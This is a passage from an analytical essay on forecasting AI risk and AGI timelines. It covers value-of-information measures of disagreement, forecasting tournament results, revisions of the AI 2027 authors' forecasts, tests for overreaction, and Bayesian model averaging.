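They calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question did best. The median pair on that question were two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding the dangerous abilities and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes p about 22%.

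| | Now | If METR finds them | If METR doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake's forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement, in bits | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.33 |

Weighting the last two columns by 22% and 78% gives an expected disagreement of 1.55 bits, 5.35% less than now. The researchers take 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap and say it should shrink to 21.48 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. By either method, waiting seven years for the answer to the best question on the list should narrow the gap by roughly one point.

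Most of that convergence comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes a little less concerned. Blake's view hardly changes in either case. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, raising their estimate tenfold to 1%, but sees only a 1% chance of one. The concerned group puts that chance at 25%, and so expects the question to change the sceptics' minds about 120 times as much, measured by VOI, as the sceptics themselves expect.

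Other questions would push the groups further apart. If the alignment researchers don't halve their estimates, concerned participants will grow more worried and the sceptics' views won't change. For the median pair on that question, disagreement should rise by about 10%. Economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 would also increase disagreement, because participants couldn't agree on what it would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. The groups also gave such growth very different chances (43% and 2%).

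The two groups' longer forecasts help to explain why evidence from before 2030 does so little to settle their disagreement. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, so news that AI is becoming more capable can't do much to separate them. They differ over how soon it becomes dangerous. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to at least one very bad outcome from a set that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, all caused by AI. The concerned group placed 35 percentage points of its total before 2100, while the sceptics placed 7.6 before 2100 and 20 after 2200.

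### Would a decisive question already have settled the dispute?

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the lack of strong cruxes is unsurprising. It argues that if people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less."

This is wrong as a matter of logic, and a footnote in the full report gives a counterexample. Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise (0.1% for Alice and 0.7% for Bob). They differ mainly on how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Their present forecasts don't require them to agree before 2030, but by then one of them will have come round almost completely, and the VOD is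 99% of its maximum.

Something close to the institute's claim is true, however. Suppose that two forecasters give the crux event the same probability. Each forecaster's two conditional forecasts, weighted by that probability, must average to her current forecast, so the gap between the forecasters must also average to the current gap. The formula for disagreement is jointly convex, so the average disagreement after the answer is at least as large as the disagreement now. A question can therefore be expected to reduce disagreement only if the two people already give it different probabilities. For example, if Yael's 31.5% is the right probability for the METR finding, the gap between Yael and Blake stays at 22.7 points on average. If Blake's 15% is right, it narrows by 1.8 points on average.

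A near-term question can therefore settle a long-range dispute only if the two sides disagree sharply about its answer and agree about what that answer would imply. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps couldn't find a near-term question on which they disagreed sharply. The institute's two groups did find some, such as the METR finding, which one group thought 25% likely and the other 1%. But whatever the answer, their long-range forecasts would still be more than twenty points apart.

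The institute's argument is stronger as a claim about which disputes last. Alice and Bob know exactly what they disagree about, so they can focus on whether growth will explode, and some pairs like them will agree before 2030. The disputes that last for years will tend to be the ones that nobody could reduce to a single checkable question. That makes strong cruxes rare in old disputes, but it doesn't show that looking for them is pointless.

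### Searching for better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute had already searched for informative events in a project called Conditional Trees, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given an earlier event in the person's tree. This rule excluded dramatic but very improbable events that score badly on value of information (VOI). The institute wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews.

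Eight superforecasters then judged 13 of these questions alongside the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions.

| Question | Where it came from | Average % of maximum VOI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.3 |
| AI systems freeze assets, block voting or restrict movement for a sizeable share of a country's people | Interviews | 3.6 |
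| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.7 |
| Success of OpenAI's "superalignment" project | Platforms | 0.3 |
| A long-running bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test | Platforms | 0.3 |

Interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as platform questions due by then, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

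Platform users mostly pick questions because they find them interesting in themselves, so this was an easy standard to beat. Harms from AI made up 20% of the topics the experts raised but only 7% of those on the platforms, which focused more on how fast AI would improve. An average over eight people can depend heavily on one of them, and the judges were rating their own future reactions, which may be hard to predict. One reader of the study wondered why the experts were so sure that a serious incident would be a bad sign, when it might also frighten governments into acting.

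Still, the study is evidence that careful interviews find better questions than choosing by popularity does. The process took a lot of labour, and the best question for 2030 had under 4% of the value of knowing the eventual outcome for certain.

### Does accuracy on short questions carry over to long ones?

An outsider deciding which group to trust can also use these forecasts. If by 2030 the US government requires AI systems to be tested before deployment, that is 8 to 1 evidence that the concerned group are the better forecasters, because they gave it an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%. If it doesn't, that is 4.5 to 1 evidence for the sceptics. Neither group's median member thought this question had any bearing on catastrophe. The outsider would learn which group better understands AI policy in the 2020s, but this helps her judge their forecasts for 2100 only if people who are accurate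 about the next few years are also more accurate about the distant future.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the difficulty as one of slow feedback and hard-to-find proxies for long-run outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's best data on it come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 and from which it later recruited its sceptics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially move either side, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,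 2025).

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated what AI systems would achieve, and the table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results.

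| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favour of the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters' median forecast for an Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, which Kass and Raftery would call strong evidence. But the four results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than almost anybody had expected, so the true figure could be as low as 4 to 1. The results are also evidence about who foresaw AI progress, and sceptics in the 2023 project said that progress on AI coding, for instance, would not change their forecasts of catastrophe.

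Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, where the experts made errors of their own. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 2022 to 2025 questions with their forecasts of long-run risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

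The tournament is weak evidence that short-run accuracy is unrelated to views on extinction. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of forecasters was only 0.18 standard deviations, and accuracy that varies so little can hardly correlate with anything. Many of the questions were too easy to show who forecasts well, because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, and so did extending the current trend. Still, nobody can yet cite the tournament's short-run scores as a reason to believe either side about extinction.

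Harder questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds shift by a factor of 9 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, they shift by a factor of 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour.

People may also change their minds more than they expect to. During the eight weeks of the 2023 project, one concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, which divides the odds by 3.5. This was partly because the public had begun to worry about AI, a development that wasn't on the list of questions. To learn how often this happens, researchers need forecasts from the same people year after year, which the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now collects on AI progress.

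## When should a few years of evidence move a long-range forecast a lot?

In 2021 Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median date of 2060 for AGI. By April 2025 his median was 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from roughly 2050 to 2030 during 2020, though those two figures answer slightly different questions. Both histories come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. That is close to the "strong AGI" of the essay written with Narayanan and Kapoor, and a higher bar than the automated coder.

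A few years of evidence moved these forecasts by decades. Much of that change need not have been a mistake, even though the calculations so far make it look like one. Data that can't distinguish between two model structures can still determine the parameter values within each, and a forecast with a near date can soon be proved wrong.

### Learning a number without learning the mechanism

Suppose two exponential curves both start at a time horizon of 12 hours, but one doubles every four months and the other every seven. The gap between them grows in proportion to time, so it is sizeable early on. With the earlier example's assumptions of a reading every two months and an error of one doubling in each, the expected evidence for the right curve after one year is about 8 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 for the exponential curve E against the superexponential curve S.

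That year of readings can move a forecast date by years. The AI Futures Project's old marker for the automated coder, a horizon of 125 years of human work, is 14.3 doublings above 12 hours. AI gets there in 4.8 years if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 8.4 years if it doubles every seven. Someone sure that growth is exponential should therefore move her date by up to three and a half years. But she would have learned almost nothing about whether growth is exponential. On curve S, AI reaches the same threshold after 2.6 years, and on a curve with a low enough ceiling it never does.

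The choice of model structure also determines how long a forecast assumes a newly measured growth rate will last. The fast growth since 2024 may fade, as Kokotajlo once expected, when companies run out of room to scale up reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that if the fast growth lasts, AI progress may depend less on growth in computing power than people had thought. A forecaster who enters a four-month doubling time into her model still has to choose between these possibilities.

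Numbers like this can go out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that their full-year prediction for METR's time horizon, made in mid-January, already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### Forecasts with a deadline

Suppose one model gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date and another gives it 5%. If the date passes without the event, the odds shift towards the second model by a factor of 1.9 (95/50). If the event happens, they shift towards the first by a factor of 10 (50/5).

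In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of this at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He proposed counting the prediction as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously can't automate AI research, do all the remote scientific work of a typical company, or do the vast majority of remote office jobs.

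Anthropic gave no probability for its prediction. If "we expect" means 50%, a miss favours Greenblatt's view by 1.9 to 1 and a success favours Anthropic's by 8 to 1. Some of the company's other wording sounds more like 25%, in which case a miss favours Greenblatt's by only 1.25 to 1. Greenblatt warns against reading too much into one miss, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. But if the prediction fails, he wants the people who made it to admit that and update.

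It may be possible to test the forecast before July 2027, because AI would have to pass certain milestones on the way. Anthropic hadn't published any, so Greenblatt compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to fit Anthropic's forecast. On his schedule, AI systems would succeed most of the time at two-week engineering tasks inside an AI company by June 2026, and at tasks of many months by September. OpenAI's own estimate for October 2026 was a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI is a different company, research tasks aren't only engineering, and the schedule is Greenblatt's guess at Anthropic's view, but the gap is still very large.

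The low success rate in October can't count heavily against the 50% forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a low rate had a 10% chance if powerful AI was going to arrive on time and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Anthropic's forecast of even odds then gave the low rate a 50% chance overall, and Greenblatt's gave it 85%. The evidence favors Greenblatt's forecast by 1.7 to 1, nearly as much as the missed deadline itself would, and it arrived nine months sooner. Because a 50% forecast already gives a 50% chance that powerful AI won't arrive on time, a missed deadline can never count against it by more than 2 to 1. For a 95% forecast, the limit is 20 to 1.

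Most long-range models spread their probability much more thinly than this. Suppose model A gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't yet arrived (a hazard of 10%), and model B gives it 2%. The probability of n years without transformative AI is 0.9ⁿ under A and 0.98ⁿ under B, so each such year multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.98/0.9, or about 1.09.

| Uneventful years | Chance under A | Chance under B | Evidence for B | B's probability, from even odds |
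| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 49% | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Three years without an arrival should hardly change the forecast, and it would take 35 such years to reach Kass and Raftery's threshold for strong evidence. An arrival in the third year would favor model A by 4.2 to 1.

Someone who holds model A always has a median 6.6 years away, so each January she makes her published date a year later. She has kept the same model throughout, and the quiet years have given her little reason to drop it, but to an outsider she seems to keep being wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the time left before it was shrinking.

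The normal-technology view carries the opposite risk. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025, and they declined to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045. Quiet years can't hurt a view like that, but one abrupt year could. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that if they are wrong, they will more likely be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong".

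### Why two forecasters kept changing their dates

The AI Futures Project lists the reasons that Kokotajlo and Lifland can remember or have on record for many of their changes.

| When | Whose median for AGI | Change | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2050 to 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably fast progress, such as GPT-4 |
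| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | He forgets; partly the company of people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early versions of his own model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about what benchmarks leave out |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
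| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |

Lifland's two biggest changes, which totaled 22 years, came after he was surprised by what AI could do. His initial forecast was much like someone else's, and he had discounted the views of people in AI because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. Because that forecast was so weakly grounded, a few years of unexpected progress could reasonably change it a lot.

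By contrast, most of the 2025 changes with a stated reason came from rebuilding a model or hearing a better argument. Kokotajlo suspected that events had shaped his intuitions too, and named the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which an AI system learns from huge quantities of text. In August he moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. By January 2026 his median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

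Several newspapers then exaggerated how far the *AI 2027* group had pushed back its predicted date. They compared the old forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new forecast's median. The medians in April 2025 had been 2028 and 2031.

In April 2026 the medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, and those for the automated coder moved by a similar amount. This time they moved because of developments in AI. Besides the faster doubling time, AI Futures Project pointed to the use of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight to the researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation, because if none of them expected it by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

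By August the AI Futures Project's dates had moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasts now assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some members had already been assuming this, but the group had never settled the matter, so the older dates aren't strictly comparable. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, gives the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030. A miss would favour a sceptic who says 5% by 2.4 to 1, but under the new condition it counts only if everyone agrees that nobody held AI back.

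Three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave nearly the same date. One extrapolates the time horizon, another the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and the third the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and took it as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It justifies less confidence than agreement among three independent estimates would, because all three feed the same model, with the same projection of computing power and research staff. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified version before he chose his numbers for programmers' speed-up.

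### Scoring AI 2027 against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project also compared its scenario with what happened and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
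| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends a good deal on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. METR's time horizon scores 104% against a central run of the group's original model and 66% against the curve it published with the scenario, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research scored poorly mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for the start of the story, as a reply on Second Thoughts explains.

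In August the group regraded the scenario at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of that rise may be because the group had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the grading.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by its grade gives a new date. In the scenario, the automated coder arrives in early 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace it takes 2.3 years and arrives in mid-2027. At 90% it arrives in about March 2027, and at 60% in early 2028, so the whole range of plausible grades shifts the date by only a year. In February the group found that allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff pushed the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. That shift is larger than the difference between grades of 65% and 75%, which is about four months.

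Stretching the timeline also keeps the scenario's sequence of events. It assumes that automating research will set off an explosion, and changes only the date. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every number in the table above without changing their view of what comes next. The scenario's claims about events could also fail outright, which a percentage can't show. One has failed so far. The scenario has the Chinese government merging its AI companies' efforts and giving them priority for computing power in mid-2026, but by August the group had seen no sign of that.

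The speed-up of AI research is the measurement closest to the dispute. *AI 2027* puts it at 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is similar, at about twice the pace of a year earlier, though the two figures have different baselines. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to fit both the scenario and much weaker feedback. In February the graders guessed that it would still be hard at the end of 2026 to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

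### Did they change their minds too often?

Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then part of the way back, which can look like overreaction. The economists Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for overreaction in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021). The test starts from the idea that a rational person who changes her mind a lot should, on average, become more certain.

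They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If she revises p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since a consistent forecaster can't expect to move up or down on average, q averages p, and the right-hand side averages zero.

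Here is an invented series, for someone who revises the chance of some event from 40% to 20%, then to 45%, then to 25%.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 20% | 0.0400 | 0.0800 |
| 20% to 45% | 0.0625 | −0.0875 |
| 45% to 25% | 0.0400 | 0.0600 |
| Total | 0.1425 | 0.0525 |

She moved 2.7 times as much as her gain in certainty would justify. But a rational person's movement matches her gain in certainty only on average over everything that might have happened, and she will sometimes receive news that points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the question eventually gets an answer and a rational person starts at 40%, there is at most a 5% chance that her total movement in a single series exceeds about 2.6. At the rate in the table, the forecaster would need more than 50 such swings to reach that limit. They think the true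 limit is lower, but her movement of 0.14 is still far below it. Their main test pools many series and needs total movement of at least 3, or about 21 series like this one.

The test doesn't work directly on published AGI dates because a date, unlike a probability, has no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, is likely under some set of beliefs with extreme enough outcomes. The test therefore also needs the forecaster's variance, the square of the standard deviation. A version of the rule then applies, in which the squared changes in the expected value equal, on average, the fall in variance.

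If Kokotajlo's medians can stand in for expected values, the squares of his revisions from January 2025 to April 2026 add up to about 6 square years. If his standard deviation was six years at the start, it would need to have fallen only to about 5.5. If it was two and a half years, the same revisions would have used up nearly all his uncertainty. He has always described himself as very uncertain, so these revisions don't look excessive. His uncertainty may even have grown at times. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project answered that on average it should, but that if timelines appear to lengthen, the probability spreads over more years.

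Forecasts sometimes move without any news. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked the numbers and decided they were close to Lifland on both the automated coder and AGI. Noise like this adds to measured movement, and so does overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the gain in certainty warranted. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others.

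In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence for one long-range model over another, so overreaction is the more likely error from month to month.

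### Reading GPT-5

The reaction to GPT-5 was a good test of this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI's abilities improve fast, and they complained that disappointed readers who turned to their view had misread it. They asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their minds about where AI was heading. They also denied that the release was a failure. Hardly anyone had been using slower "thinking" models nearly a year after they came out, and use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose automatically when to use them.

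Their complaint is right about most of the movement. Suppose a reader divides her belief among three views, and that a disappointing GPT-5 has a 20% chance if AGI will arrive by 2027 and a 60% chance under either of the others. (All the numbers are invented.)

| View | Before | After a disappointing GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by 2027 | 30% | 12.5% |
| AGI in the 2030s | 40% | 50% |
| AI as normal technology | 30% | 37.5% |

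The normal-technology view gains 7.5 points because "AGI by 2027" lost probability and the total must still be 100%. But the odds between normal technology and AGI in the 2030s are still 3 to 4. Someone who moved from "AGI by 2027" straight to "normal technology" would have ignored AGI in the 2030s, which gained the most.

Greenblatt made a narrower update in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), moving probability from early dates to later ones but keeping his model of how automation would happen. He concluded that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would now need a large, trend-breaking breakthrough.

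How much a few years of evidence should move a forecaster depends on why their forecast was long or short. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, so slow gains should have moved their forecasts. Others have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and a disappointing score should barely change their forecasts.

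By April 2026 Greenblatt had revised his forecast again, this time in the opposite direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which a little more than doubles the odds. He added that his guesses were "pretty reflectively unstable".

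## How should belief be divided among rival models as data arrive?

Greenblatt more than doubled his odds by judgement and called the result unstable. A forecaster who would rather follow a rule can use Bayesian model averaging, which averages the forecasts of several models, weighting each by her probability that the model is the right one. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, recommend the method because analysts usually pick one model and treat it as if it had generated the data, which ignores their uncertainty about the choice and makes them overconfident. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) add that averaged forecasts have a lower expected loss on a logarithmic score than forecasts from a single model.

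### Four steps and three models

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Give each model a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. For each model, work out the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over its possible parameter values. (A Bayes factor is one marginal likelihood divided by another.)
3. Multiply each prior weight by the marginal likelihood, and divide by the total so that the new weights also add up to 1.
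4. Multiply each model's forecast by its new weight and add up the results.

Suppose a forecaster has a saturating, an exponential and a superexponential model, and receives a year of data. The table uses invented numbers and sets the exponential model's marginal likelihood to 1, because only the ratios between the marginal likelihoods matter.

| Model | Prior weight | Chance of transformative AI by 2035 | Marginal likelihood | Product | New weight |
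| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturating | 0.20 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 25% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Superexponential | 0.30 | 80% | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mixture | | 37% before, 42% after | | 0.93 | |

Nearly all of the five-point rise comes from the evidence against the saturating model. If the forecaster had left that model off her list, the same year of data would have moved her only from 46% to 47%, because the data barely separate the other two models.

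Her prior weights affect her forecast more than the data do. If she had given the exponential model 0.3 and the superexponential model 0.5, her forecast would have been 48% before any data arrived and 54% afterwards. Two forecasters who disagreed about the weights in this way would start eleven points apart and be twelve points apart after a year of the same data.

The example also holds each model's forecast fixed. In the full method, the data change the parameter values inside each model as well. If the year's readings shortened the exponential model's doubling time and raised its forecast from 25% to 35%, the mixture's forecast would rise another five points, to 47%, which is as much as the reweighting raised it.

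### Why a flexible model earns less weight

A model with more parameters can always fit past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so weighting models by their best fit would favour the most complicated one. The marginal likelihood corrects for this. MacKay (2003) illustrates the correction in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* by asking what comes next in the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11.

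Most people would continue the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 with 15, because the rule seems to be "add 4". But a certain cubic formula also produces all four numbers and gives −19.9 next. MacKay compares the two kinds of rule without preferring either beforehand. For the "add a number" rule, he lets the first number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50. That allows 101 × 101 sequences, so the observed one has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic rule has three adjustable fractions as well as a first number. It allows far more sequences, so the observed one has a probability of only about 2.5 in a trillion. The data therefore favour the simple rule by about forty million to one, although both rules fit perfectly.

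For a model with one parameter, MacKay gives an approximation:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (range of the parameter after the data / range before)

He calls the last term the Occam factor. If the parameter could have been anywhere in a range of width 100 and the data narrow it to a range of width 1, the model's marginal likelihood is a hundredth of its best-fit likelihood.

The forecaster chooses each parameter's prior range, which is the weak point of this method. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a bell-shaped prior with a spread of 10. Widening the spread to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the fitted model, because the prior was already nearly flat between −1 and 1, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.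 In the three-model example, cutting the superexponential model's marginal likelihood tenfold would lower the forecast from 42% to 24%, with no change in the data.

Yao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one of the 15 candidate models was exactly right. With plenty of data, almost every method they tried put all its weight on that model. Bayesian model averaging didn't, which they attribute to the priors on the parameters.

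For AI growth curves, the Occam penalty on a superexponential model depends on which curves its prior covers. METR's readings barely constrain curvature, so they hardly narrow a prior that covers only mild superexponential growth, and the Occam factor is close to 1. If a forecaster's prior also covers curves on which each doubling takes half as long as the last, her superexponential model loses weight, because those curves would have reached infinity within months and the existing readings rule them out.

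The penalty for extra parameters applies to saturating models too. Ge and colleagues fitted METR's series more closely than METR's exponential did, but their curve has more parameters, so the closer fit alone doesn't justify giving it more weight. With their more elaborate model, a forecaster can explain any continued growth by adding another breakthrough. Each breakthrough adds a date and a size to choose, and the marginal likelihood penalizes that freedom.

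### Benchmarks that rise together

Forecast errors on different benchmarks are rarely independent, because one new AI system can raise the scores on many benchmarks at once. Multiplying the evidence from several benchmarks therefore usually counts some of it more than once.

A standard correction is to work out an effective sample size. If n readings have equally large errors and any two of those errors have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

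n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. The forecaster can then temper the likelihoods, which means raising each one to a power below 1 before she multiplies. Here the power is 1.2/5, or 0.24.

Suppose five benchmarks each gave the ratios 0.5, 1 and 1.1 from the earlier table. If she counts them as independent, her forecast for 2035 rises from 37% to 52%. With tempering, it rises to 43%, one percentage point higher than with a single benchmark.

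If the four AI results from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.6 independent results, and the evidence for the experts would fall from 65:1 to about 5:1.

The correlation is usually a guess, because a few years of scores are too little data to estimate it well. Tempering can also discard good evidence. If two models disagree about the gap between two benchmarks, an error that both benchmarks share cancels out, so the comparison is more informative than the formula implies. Where possible, it is better to include the shared error in each model as an unknown quantity, such as the amount by which METR's tasks overstate every system's ability.

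### When every model on the list is wrong

Statisticians call a problem closed if one of the candidate models is the true one, and open if none is and nobody can write the true one down. Bayesian model averaging suits the closed case. Yao and colleagues explain that in the open case, the method still eventually gives all the weight to the one model closest to the truth by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

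In one example, the observations come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Each new observation favours the candidate at 3 over the candidate at 4 by an average factor of about 1.1. After 50 observations the odds are typically around 150 to 1, and after 100 they are around 22,000 to 1, so the analyst becomes almost certain of the candidate at 3, even though it is wrong.

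Long-range AI forecasting is almost certainly an open problem, meaning that none of the candidate models is correct. The fast growth since 2024 might last until companies run out of room to scale up reinforcement learning, then resume after a later breakthrough. None of the three models in the example describes that, but one of them would still match the readings best. With enough readings, that model would get nearly all the weight, and its 2%, 25% or 80% for 2035 would become the forecast.

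*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends checking whether the favoured model fits the data adequately, as well as whether it beats its rivals. One way is to simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison.

A forecaster can also add a catch-all to the list, a deliberately vague model that spreads its predictions widely, and give it a weight of, say, 10%. If a reading arrives that had a 1% chance under every named model and a 10% chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's weight rises to 53%. This is a sign that she needs a new model, but she has to come up with it herself, because, as MacKay says, Bayes' rule doesn't tell anyone how to invent models.

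Yao and colleagues' own remedy is stacking, which drops the question of which model is true and looks for the blend that predicts best. The analyst tests every model by the leave-one-out method, as in the reanalysis of METR's data, and then chooses the weights that maximise

the average of log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … )

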